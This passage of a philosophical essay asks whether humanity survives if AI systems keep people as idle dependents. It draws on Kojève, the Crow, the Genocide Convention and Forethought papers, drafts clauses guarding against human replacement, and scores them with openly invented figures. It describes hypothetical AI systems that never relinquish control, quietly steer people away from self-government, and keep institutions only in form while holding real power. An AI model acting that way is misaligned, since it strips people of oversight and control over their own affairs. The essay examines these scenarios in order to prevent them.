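The philosopher Alexandre Kojève would have sided with Ruth, and he thought humanity could end without anybody being unhappy. Literary Hub's *What Does It Mean to Be Human According to Philosopher Alexandre Kojeve* traces the idea of an end of humanity to the lectures on Hegel he gave in Paris in the 1930s. On his account, Man is a being who refuses to accept the world as he finds it and changes it by fighting and working. He fights above all for others to recognise him as a free person. Once a worldwide state recognises everybody, nothing remains to fight for, and both history and Man come to an end.

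In a footnote written in 1946, Kojève says that the end of humanity would not be a biological catastrophe, because the species would live on in harmony with nature. Wars, revolutions and philosophy would disappear, but people would keep art, love, play and everything else that makes them happy. These people sound much like dependents who produce nothing.

In 1959 Kojève decided that the footnote came close to contradicting itself. Stoekl (1994), in *‘Round Dusk*, quotes his reasoning. Kojève argued that if Man becomes an animal again, his art must be an animal's art, and people will put up buildings "as birds build their nests and spiders spin their webs". They will respond to one another's sounds by reflex, like bees. He now preferred to call such creatures content rather than happy.

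A trip to Japan then changed his mind about whether this had to happen. He believed that Japan had gone almost three centuries without war, and that its nobles had neither risked their lives nor worked. Instead they devoted themselves to the tea ceremony, Noh theatre and flower arranging, which he called snobbery. No animal can be a snob, he reasoned, so they were still human. Like the kept but active people, these nobles produced nothing and kept up demanding traditions, but they also ruled the peasants who fed them.

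Stoekl argues that if the nobles really lived outside history, they should be no more human than Kojève's bees, because Kojève holds that history makes people human. Kojève also had his facts wrong, because tens of thousands of Japanese peasants rebelled at Shimabara in 1637 and the government needed a large army to defeat them.

A bigger weakness is Kojève's inference that people with nothing to fight for would have nothing to say. The idle people tell jokes, break off engagements and explain to their friends why they did it. It is hard to see why the absence of war would turn any of this into reflex. If Kojève only means that the word "Man" should be kept for people who fight and work, Omar can accept that and still call the idle people human beings.

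### Losing the future without dying out

Ruth and Omar could set extinction aside and ask whether humanity has lost its future. An existential catastrophe, in the sense popularised by Bostrom and Ord, destroys humanity's long-term potential or drastically and permanently reduces it. Extinction is one way this can happen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists two others: a collapse from which civilisation can never rebuild and the permanent loss of human influence.

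Bostrom says a small human population surviving in misery would be an existential catastrophe. Finneron-Burns says humanity has gone extinct when only a similar remnant is left. Bostrom can say how bad the outcome is without claiming that the survivors are not humanity. Similarly, Ruth and Omar can both call the idle world an existential catastrophe, provided nobody can ever get out of it.

People disagree about what humanity's potential is, so the category doesn't settle everything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that calling a loss of influence existential involves a value judgment about which kinds of influence matter. A welfarist who thought the idle people were as happy as humans could ever be would deny that humanity had lost any potential. A similar disagreement arises over machine successors. The analysis counts human extinction as existential because it assumes that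 humanity's prospects would disappear with the species. Anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to define what makes them a continuation of us.

It also means a low risk of extinction is only mildly reassuring. Suppose we had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding each of the three endpoints. The same event might cause more than one, so we can't just multiply these chances to find the chance of avoiding all three. That chance would be 90 per cent if the three always came together, but only 70 per cent if no two could happen together.

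### The Crow after the buffalo

The Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains, have already lived through the end of their way of life. In *Radical Hope*, Lear (2006) starts from a remark their chief, Plenty Coups, made near the end of his life. When the buffalo went away, he said, his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened". According to The Christian Century's review of the book, Plenty Coups spoke freely to an interviewer in 1927 about life before the mid-1880s but would say nothing about the years since.

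In The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Charles Taylor explains that Lear takes the words more literally than as a possible sign of depression. Crow life revolved around hunting buffalo and fighting to protect the hunting grounds. A warrior won honour by counting coups, for instance by planting a stick in the ground in front of the enemy and defending it to the death. After the Crow moved to a reservation, a man could still push a stick into the ground, but nothing he did with it would be counting coups. Lear contrasts someone who can't have a buffalo burger because the last buffalo is dead with someone in a future without restaurants, where nothing anyone said would be ordering a meal.

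In a world where people are kept as dependents, they could mark ballots and count them, but they would not be electing anyone if the result bound nobody.

Taylor thinks people in modern societies find it hard to imagine how much the Crow lost. If classical music disappeared, a violinist would suffer badly, but she could still be a wife, earn a living or join a political movement. Among the Crow, even children's names and the reasons for women's dances came from war. One Crow woman said she was trying to live a life she did not understand. The idle people have lost far more occupations, but their friendships and love affairs still make sense to them, so their loss may be less complete than the Crow's.

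The Crow also recovered. As a boy, Plenty Coups had a dream that seemed to foretell the end of the old life and told him to learn from others, as the chickadee does by listening. The dream gave his people what Lear calls radical hope, a hope for something good that they could not yet describe. They took up farming, and Plenty Coups urged young people to go to university so that white people could not use their knowledge to oppress the Crow. Early in the twentieth century, Crow delegations to Washington managed to keep control of large territories. In 1941, after more than sixty years without a Sun Dance, the Crow began holding one again, though they learned it from the Shoshone and it differed from the dance their grandparents had known.

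Omar's way of speaking fits this history much better than Ruth's. Something did end in the 1880s, as Plenty Coups said. But the people who lost it were still the Crow, and they worked out another way to live. The delegates in Washington were defending their own people's land, which would not have been true if the Crow had ended with the buffalo.

A kept humanity would have a harder time than the Crow, who could learn from their neighbours and sometimes persuade the government they dealt with. People in the kept worlds would have only old books and their keepers to learn from, and they might not be able to persuade the keepers of anything. Not every people in the Crow's position recovered as they did. Taylor writes that many Native communities have suffered from despair, addiction and violence for generations.

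### Extinct in the wild

The International Union for Conservation of Nature, which maintains the Red List of threatened species, calls a species "extinct in the wild" if it survives only in human care or in populations well outside its natural range. It calls a species "extinct" if it has no living members anywhere.

In 2000 the IUCN classified the scimitar-horned oryx, an antelope from the edges of the Sahara, as "extinct in the wild", though zoos still had some. According to ZSL, the charity that runs London Zoo, animals from several zoos joined a founding herd that was returned to Chad and has since produced 510 calves in the wild. In December 2023 the IUCN moved the species to "endangered". Sahara Conservation's *Milestone* (2023) puts the wild population at 600. The IUCN gives a more cautious figure of at least 140 mature animals, quoted in *Extinct in the Wild No Longer*.

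The oryx released in Chad belong to the same species that lived in the wild before 2000. The animals in zoos were oryx all along, though they had lost their way of living. Omar can say the same about kept people. Ruth can fairly reply that the IUCN is only asking a biological question, and that much of what makes us human comes from teaching. Even some birds need teaching. When biologists started returning whooping cranes to the eastern United States in 2001, there were no older cranes to show the young ones the way south, so pilots in ultralight aircraft had to lead them from Wisconsin to Florida.

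The oryx also returned to the desert only because people wanted them there, bred them for release and took them back. Such returns are uncommon. People have taken 95 species that were extinct in the wild into care since 1950, and ZSL describes the oryx as the first in its own programme for these species to move to a safer category. AI systems that kept people comfortable might never try to free them.

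### Claims and the chance of recovery

One argument that humanity continues badly is that the dependents still have claims on everyone else. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) applies contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She concludes that extinction would be wrong only because of the pain, death and psychological trauma it caused existing people, not because civilisation would be lost or millions would never be born. People who produce nothing can also suffer pain, death and trauma, so contractualists would protect them like anyone else.

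Ruth can accept this and still say that humanity is gone, because she can also say that it would be wrong to harm the people who remain. So the argument doesn't refute her, but it does show that her way of speaking is risky, since people find it easier to ignore claims if they have been told that nobody is left to make them. When an Aboriginal Tasmanian woman called Truganini died in 1876, colonists declared her people extinct. Descendants of other Aboriginal women were living on islands in Bass Strait at the time, and their families spent much of the next century trying to make governments admit that they existed.

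The other argument is that living people can have descendants who recover what their ancestors lost. Extinction rules that out. In the idle world, each generation has another chance, and even small chances add up. If the chance of recovery in each century is $p$, the chance that people recover within $n$ centuries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If the dependents had a one per cent chance of recovering in each century, they would have a 63 per cent chance of recovering within ten thousand years. But the chance might fall over time, because people would forget what independence was like and the machines would probably improve. If it began at ten per cent and halved every century, they would have only about a 19 per cent chance of ever recovering. Omar's hope therefore depends more on whether the chance persists than on how high it is at the start.

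### When recovery is permanently blocked

Now suppose that the AI systems will never give up control, and that for as long as there are people, the systems will gently lead every curious teenager back to the card table. Omar can then no longer appeal to the possibility of recovery.

Ruth can also make a good case that an interruption becomes an end when it is permanent. If a swimmer's heart stops and a lifeguard restarts it two minutes later, the swimmer was in great danger but did not die. American states generally define death as an irreversible loss, either of breathing and circulation or of all the functions of the brain. Perhaps humanity, too, was only interrupted as long as it could still recover, and ended when recovery became impossible.

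This is the best reply to Omar, but it doesn't prove Ruth's view. Someone who goes permanently blind has lost something irreversibly and is still alive. An irreversible loss is a death only if life depends on the thing lost. Ruth would have to show that humanity needs to govern itself, or to carry on a shared endeavour, in order to survive, as a swimmer needs a heartbeat. The case of the Crow suggests that a people can lose even the activities central to its life and still exist. The Crow did recover, but they still existed in 1890, before anyone could have known they would recover.

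Ruth's case would be much stronger if the machines altered children so that they could never reason. Like the victims of the virus, those children would lack the ability that language, science and self-government depend on. Her case is much weaker for people who could do science but never will.

The idle people would know too little about their keepers to tell whether recovery was permanently blocked or just very slow. So they might reasonably hope, as Plenty Coups did, for something they couldn't yet describe. If recovery were permanently blocked, they would be hoping in vain. Omar could still say that humanity had survived among them, but he would have lost his main reason for thinking it might one day do better.

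## What should a guarantee against replacement say?

Drafters can protect both the people who remain, as Omar would want, and the things whose loss made Ruth think that humanity had ended, so they don't have to decide which of the two is right. Finding wording that does both and still works centuries later is harder, when the people who rely on it may have nothing to offer in return.

Here are four short drafts, one for each view and one that combines them.

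> **Lives clause.** Human beings shall continue to exist and have good lives.
>
> **Control clause.** People shall keep collective control of their common affairs.
>
> **Endeavour clause.** The shared human endeavour shall continue.
>
> **Layered clause.** Every human being is entitled to live, to have what a decent life requires and to have children, and no gain to anyone else can justify taking these away. Nobody shall take from human beings the abilities, knowledge or powers that would let them govern themselves or resume work that earlier generations left. Human beings are free not to use them.

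The layered clause protects lives unconditionally. It also requires that people remain able to govern themselves and do science, whether or not they choose to. It covers only human beings because the claims of living people and the value of what already exists are reasons to keep humans in particular.

### How existing law treats a people's survival

Lawyers have written protections for peoples since the 1940s, and some of their choices are worth copying. The United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (1948) covers five acts when committed with "intent to destroy, in whole or in part" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The acts are killing its members, seriously harming them, imposing conditions of life meant to destroy the group physically, preventing births, and forcibly moving its children to another group. Roughly, a people survives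 by this standard as long as its members live and can bring up their own children, even if it has lost its government and language.

An early draft of the Genocide Convention also covered cultural genocide. According to a drafting history in the United Nations legal library, experts in the UN Secretariat had divided genocide into physical, biological and cultural kinds, but the General Assembly's legal committee voted to exclude the cultural kind. The chairman of an earlier committee worried that many governments opposed the idea and that including it would make the treaty harder to adopt, according to a UN record of the meeting. Denmark's delegate thought it showed no sense of proportion to put gas chambers and the closing of libraries in the same convention. The Soviet bloc tried to restore cultural genocide when the Assembly met to approve the final text, but lost by 31 votes to 14 with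 ten abstentions, according to JTA's *U.N. General Assembly Approves International Convention Outlawing Genocide*.

Anyone who drafts a guarantee against replacement could face the same resistance. Governments willing to promise not to exterminate anyone may refuse to promise that a language or a science will continue, and they may reject both promises if a single sentence contains them. But the ban on moving children shows that a treaty can protect more than lives without mentioning culture. When a government takes children from one group and gives them to another, the children usually survive, but their own people lose them. A guarantee could similarly forbid AI systems from taking over the raising of children against their parents' wishes.

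A guarantee against replacement should not copy the Convention's requirement of intent, since people could lose their place through a long series of changes that nobody intended to harm them. The list of protected groups is a problem too. The Khmer Rouge killed well over a million people in Cambodia between 1975 and 1979, but most of the victims belonged to the same nation and ethnic group as the killers. In 2018, a UN-backed court found two surviving leaders guilty of genocide, but only for crimes against the Vietnamese and Cham minorities. It had to treat the other killings as crimes against humanity.

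In 1966 the UN adopted two human rights covenants, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. Both open with the same article, and its second paragraph ends: "In no case may a people be deprived of its own means of subsistence." If a government took a people's fishing grounds and sent food parcels instead, they would have enough to eat but would have lost their own means of getting it. By this standard, a people survives only while it can live on what belongs to it. The governing owners meet the standard because they own the machines that feed them. The kept people don't meet it, however good their food is, because they depend on others to provide it.

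This article has been hard to use. In 1984 the chief of the Lubicon Lake Band, a Cree people in Alberta, complained to the UN's Human Rights Committee that oil and gas exploration was destroying the land where they hunted and trapped. The committee replied in 1990 that an individual could not use its complaints procedure for a right that belongs to a people, though it found that Canada had violated a different article, which protects the culture of minorities. This problem would be extreme for a guarantee covering all of humanity, because humanity has no chief or government to complain on its behalf. The guarantee should therefore let any human being complain.

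The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) gives the broadest account of what a people needs. Under it, Indigenous peoples have a right to self-determination, by which they "freely determine their political status". They also have the right to run their own local affairs, pass on their languages and histories, and be free from forced assimilation. Article 43 calls the Declaration's rights "the minimum standards for the survival, dignity and well-being" of Indigenous peoples. Giving a people only food and housing would fall well short of that minimum.

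The Declaration doesn't legally bind states, and under Article 46 nothing in it authorises breaking one up. It was written for peoples who live inside a state they can't overrule, which is roughly the position of the kept people. It would give the kept people their own schools and councils, but no right to dismiss the machines. Someone who held the agency view would find this much too little. But the Declaration is right to prohibit only forced assimilation, because this leaves people free to give up a craft or a custom they no longer want. The layered clause uses the same distinction between dropping something and having it taken away.

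### The clauses and the four cases

| | Governing owners | Kept but active people | Kept and idle people | Machine successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives clause | Satisfied | Satisfied | Disputed | Broken |
| Control clause | Satisfied | Broken | Broken | Disputed |
| Endeavour clause | Up to the owners | Satisfied | Disputed | Disputed |
| Layered clause | Satisfied | Lives protected, powers lost | Lives protected, powers lost | Disputed |

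Whether the idle people satisfy the lives clause depends on the theory of well-being. In practice the AI systems would probably decide, since nobody could overrule them. Drafters could avoid much of this dispute by leaving out the word "good" and listing things that almost every theory treats as bad, such as hunger and untreated pain.

The dispute about the control clause and the machine successors is over the meaning of "people". If self-governing conscious machines are people, then people still control their common affairs, and the clause permits what its drafters wanted to prevent. The drafters could solve this by writing "human beings" instead.

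The endeavour clause is the least clear of the four. The governing owners satisfy it if they choose to keep up the arts and sciences. The idle people satisfy it if passing on a language and some card games is enough, but not if somebody has to care whether the games last. Whether the machine successors satisfy it depends on what "human" means, because a human endeavour could be one that humans carry on or one that humans began. On the second reading, a government could let humanity die out and claim to have kept its promise.

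The two kept populations get the same result under the layered clause. In both, AI systems that people can't overrule have taken away the power to govern. This violates the clause's second sentence, but the first still protects everyone's life. An idle population that kept a working veto would satisfy the whole clause, even if it never used it.

Whether the machine successors break the layered clause depends on how the last humans disappeared. They break it if they killed those humans or stopped them having children, but not if each generation freely had fewer children than the one before. The lives clause rules out even this voluntary decline, and some drafters will prefer it for that reason. But promising that humans will always exist means promising that somebody will have children. In 1966 Romania's government, wanting more births, banned abortion for most women and made contraceptives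 very hard to get. By 1989 about ten thousand women had died, mostly after illegal abortions.

A trigger might be a reasonable compromise. *How to Make the Future Better*, by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, suggests "if… then" agreements for governing space that might take effect only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's. A guarantee could similarly require AI systems, if the population ever fell below a billion, to give generous help to anyone who wanted children and to hand back any powers that might be influencing people's decisions about having them. This would make humanity less likely to drift into extinction, without forcing anyone to be a parent.

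### Spotting a breach

A clause that gives sensible answers in all four cases is still useless if nobody can tell when someone has broken it. Counting people is easy, but finding out whether their lives are good is much harder if somebody else has shaped their opinions. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that a dictator with advanced AI would not need to spy on his subjects, because he could design a population that endorsed him. A survey of that population would find almost perfect satisfaction. Inspectors could learn more from how long people lived and how often they were ill or injured, though a welfarist cares about much more than health and lifespan.

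Occasionally reversing a decision would show whether people still had collective control, and drills could show whether they still had the powers in the layered clause. Once a year, the residents of a randomly chosen city might switch off the machines that ran their trams and run the trams themselves for a week. If they couldn't, the failure would be obvious to everyone within a day.

A breach of the endeavour clause would be much harder to notice. If astronomers stopped taking pupils today, observatories would seem to run normally for decades, and by the time the shortage of astronomers was obvious, there might be nobody left to teach the subject. Drafters could ask for a yearly count of apprentices and students, but someone would first have to decide which subjects to count.

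### Keeping only to the letter

The token human villages that Shiller would allow would satisfy the lives clause as long as the villagers were happy. The control clause would be nearly as easy to evade. After Augustus took power in Rome, the Senate still met and citizens still elected consuls, but he held the real power. AI systems could likewise preserve every parliament in the world while holding the real power themselves. A single observatory with three astronomers might be enough to satisfy the endeavour clause.

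The layered clause has loopholes too. A rule that allowed each couple one child would let everybody have children but would halve every generation. Starting from eight billion people, there would be

$$\frac{8\times10^{9}}{2^{33}} \approx 0.9$$

of a person left after 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. So the clause needs a further sentence that forbids any limit on births low enough to make the population shrink. The word "knowledge" also needs more detail, since a library is little use to people who have never learned to read its books. Drills would catch some of this, because people can't run a tram on knowledge that exists only in an archive.

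### People who choose to be idle

Some people will want an idle life, and a guarantee shouldn't treat that as a fault. *What is lock in* describes Toby Ord's distinction between an enforced dystopia, which a small group imposes on everyone else, and a desired dystopia, which people want even though it is far worse than what they could have had. A world where people freely chose idleness would be a desired dystopia at worst, and on some theories of well-being it wouldn't be a dystopia at all.

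The endeavour clause would burden idle people the most. If nobody wanted to do research or learn a craft, the only way to satisfy it would be to force people to. The control clause could be much less demanding. Australia fines people who don't vote, and few Australians feel that this imposes a way of life on them. The lives clause would require nothing of idle people unless births fell too far.

The layered clause lets adults do as they like, except that somebody has to take part in the drills and children have to learn enough to be able to choose a different life. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, because more schooling would have threatened their religion and way of life. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, arguing that the children might want to be pianists or astronauts and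 that the court should hear from them. Idle parents might argue just as the Amish parents did, and drafters who chose the layered clause would have to agree with Douglas. The clause would restrict idle families mainly while the children were growing up, so that the children could later choose freely whether to be idle.

### People whom a clause leaves out

The lives clause guarantees that human beings will exist, so killing nine out of ten of them would not violate it. It gives no particular person a claim, which is why the layered clause begins with "every human being".

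The control clause protects the majority better than it protects minorities. A population in full control of its affairs could vote to let a minority starve, and people like Kittay's daughter Sesha, who will never vote, would have to rely on the goodwill of those who do. The endeavour clause is worse in this respect, since it gives musicians and scientists a better claim to protection than someone who does nothing but sit with friends. Both clauses could work well, but they should come with a separate protection for each person's life.

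None of the four clauses protects conscious machines. If such machines exist, they will need a guarantee of their own.

### Fixing a mistake for ever

*The goal should be to cause the future to be great* argues that we should aim for a future that is great on its own terms, and that it would be a tragedy to lock in any present society's moral opinions. If the Romans had been able to lock in theirs two thousand years ago, we would presumably still have slavery.

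No government has ever been able to do this, because a constitution works only as long as later generations are willing to enforce it. Forethought explains how AI could remove that limit. A dominant power could train an AI system whose only goal was to enforce a particular constitution, and give it authority over the police and the army. The power could store copies of the original system in several places and use the original to check that later versions still had the same goal. It would be as if Americans could still ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton how to interpret their constitution. Two countries could bind themselves to a treaty in the same way, if each could verify that the other's military and police AI obeyed it.

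People who produced nothing would gain a lot from an enforcer like this, since it would protect them even if they had no power. But it would enforce bad ideas just as reliably as good ones. If the lives clause defined a good life as a pleasant one and hedonism turned out to be false, the enforcer might go on supplying pleasure for a million years.

One solution is to let promises expire. Forethought recommends that every major new law or institution should lapse, perhaps after twenty years or a fixed amount of computing, unless people renew it. Thomas Jefferson proposed to Madison that every constitution should expire after 19 years, because his mortality tables showed that most of the adults who had agreed to it would be dead by then. His calculation would give a very different answer if people stopped ageing. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications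 satellites, began under interim agreements, and other countries were more willing to join the United States because the terms were not yet final.

Temporary promises would be dangerous for dependents, though. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) points out that when a fixed-term deal runs out, the new terms will favour whoever has become stronger, and that both sides may race to be stronger by then. People whose work nobody needs would probably be weaker at each renewal, so if their guarantee expired after twenty years, they might never get another.

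A better guarantee would make the protections permanent and let the powers that people hand over to machines expire. A city might let an AI system run its water supply for ten years, after which control would return to the council automatically unless it voted to extend the arrangement.

The layered clause could imitate the structure of Germany's constitution. Parliament can change most of that document with two-thirds majorities, but Article 79 forbids any amendment that would affect the principle of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. A guarantee could likewise protect people's lives permanently and let later generations revise the list of abilities and powers. They might discover, for example, that self-government depends heavily on people being able to read computer code and not at all on their running trams.

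Permanently protecting human lives might be a mistake if Shiller is right that happier machines should replace us, but it would probably be a small one. The layered clause would forbid removing people to make room for machines, but it would allow building happy machines where nobody lives. Forethought notes that the sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. A machine civilisation that could use the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the Earth to us.

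### What recent proposals assume

Researchers have started to propose commitments for a world after AGI, and most of the proposals depend on one of the three views, often without naming it. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) say that to benefit from AI, humanity needs an arrangement for living alongside it in which "humans retain meaningful agency", and enough stability among rival powers to build that arrangement. This is close to the agency view, but a welfarist could also accept it, because it treats agency as a condition for benefiting from AI.

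Keep The Future Human proposes doing without AGI and using only AI that people can control as a tool, "rather than an uncontrollable rival or replacement". It too belongs with the agency view, since it treats losing control and being replaced as parts of the same danger. Its supporters think such tools could supply almost everything people want from AGI. If they are right, we could avoid the kept worlds without giving up much, but the plan would not protect people in a country where somebody built AGI anyway.

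Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* recommends aiming for "viatopia" rather than choosing a final destination. Viatopia is an intermediate society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. It would keep its options open, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise debate so that better arguments tended to win. This sounds like the agency view with some of the project view added, because people would have to steer their society and keep arguing about where it should go.

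But the formal definition of viatopia is about value. A society qualifies if its prospects are worth at least half as much as a guarantee of the best feasible outcome. If a kind machine governed better than people did, a society whose people were content but had no say might qualify too. Forethought allows for the view that no future reached by a bad process could be near-best, and someone who holds that view could still object to the machine governing. So whether viatopia would protect self-government depends on the reader's values.

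*Persistent Path-Dependence* is closer to the welfarist view. In it, Forethought argues that an AI takeover is bad in the long run only if the machines' civilisation would be worse than ours. It also argues that human extinction would mostly change who occupies our part of the universe, since another species or aliens might well take our place. These claims about the value of the long-term future leave open what makes a future valuable, but they give a future no extra weight for being human.

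Forethought's essay on early agreements makes a different kind of case, which rests on insurance. Suppose that the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining overwhelming power from AI. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would be left with 1. If each country cares about the order of magnitude of what it ends up with, then the gamble is worth only as much to it as a certain

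$$\sqrt{10{,}000 \times 1} = 100$$

units, while an equal split would give it 5,000. Both should therefore want to agree to share before either knows who would win. Forethought counts it in favour of such deals that all parties improve their prospects by their own lights, which is close to a desire theory of well-being, but also values the variety of moral outlooks that shared power would preserve.

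The same reasoning applies to a guarantee for dependents. As long as nobody knows which country, company or AI system will end up in charge, nearly everyone has a reason to insure against being at its mercy. Once one of them has won, it no longer needs the insurance. Enforcement is the weak point, as Forethought admits, because a country that could take everything by breaking the deal would have little reason to worry about its reputation.

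People might also sign away too much of their claim on future resources. Forethought suggests that nobody should be able to commit more than, say, 10 per cent of it, and that deals might be voided later if one side had badly misjudged the terms. The cap would fit well in the layered clause, because without it people could sell what they were supposed to live on.

*Carving up the future* proposes a "floor", a list of futures that nearly everyone would want to rule out. The list includes designing minds to lie about whether they are suffering, which a welfarist would object to, and an immortal sadistic dictator, which someone who holds the agency view would object to. It also includes a permanent, stagnant monoculture, which is as close as any of these proposals comes to the project view.

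*Carving up the future* also recommends publishing drafts now, because negotiators in a hurry tend to borrow existing text. Spain and Portugal agreed on how to divide the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return, while he still believed he had been to Asia. The appendix to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty in plain English. A treaty setting up such a project would be a natural place for a guarantee, since the project's members would be deciding what the new systems were allowed to do.

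### Choosing a clause without knowing which view is right

Drafters must choose a clause before philosophers agree, but they can estimate how likely each view is to be right and how much would be lost on each view if they chose the wrong clause. Suppose they give the welfarist view a 60 per cent chance, the agency view 25 per cent and the project view 15 per cent, and score losses from 0 (no loss) to 100 (as bad as extinction). All these figures are invented.

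| | Loss on the welfarist view | Loss on the agency view | Loss on the project view | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives clause | 0 | 80 | 70 | 30.5 |
| Control clause | 20 | 0 | 30 | 16.5 |
| Endeavour clause | 25 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| Layered clause | 5 | 20 | 25 | 11.75 |

The scores assume that under the lives clause humanity ends up kept and idle, which costs a welfarist nothing but is very bad on the other two views. Under the control clause, people govern themselves less comfortably than machines would govern them, and may neglect the arts and sciences. The layered clause costs a little comfort, because of the drills and the schooling, and carries some risk that people will never use what they have kept. Its expected loss is

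$$0.6\times5 + 0.25\times20 + 0.15\times25 = 11.75$$

and this is the lowest of the four. Drafters who simply followed the likeliest view would have chosen the lives clause, which has the highest.

The layered clause is the best choice for a fairly wide range of credences. The lives clause is better only if drafters are more than about 92 per cent sure of the welfarist view, assuming the agency and project views stay in the same proportion to each other. The control clause is better once drafters give the agency view more than about a 39 per cent chance, assuming the other two views stay in their original proportion.

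The estimated losses matter as much as the credences. Unused powers may decay, and if the drafters thought this likely, they might raise the layered clause's loss on the agency view from 20 to 60. Its expected loss would then be 21.75, and the control clause would be better. So the case for the layered clause depends heavily on whether the drills work.

The common scale is the most questionable part of the example. It treats extinction as equally bad on every view, although a welfarist thinking of $10^{15}$ future people may believe that far more is at stake than anyone else does. If the drafters multiplied all the welfarist losses by a hundred, the layered clause would have an expected loss of about 309, while the lives clause would stay at 30.5. Philosophers have no agreed way to compare the stakes on different moral views.

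That problem is less serious if the lives clause is also risky on the welfarist view. The table assumes that the keepers stay kind forever. Suppose instead that they have a one in ten chance of turning cruel, that this would be as bad as extinction, and that people who had kept the power to stop the machines could prevent it. The lives clause then has an expected loss of 10 on the welfarist view, more than the layered clause's 5. The layered clause is now better than the lives clause on all three views, so neither the credences nor the scale affects the choice between them. With the other figures unchanged, this holds for any chance of cruelty above one in twenty.
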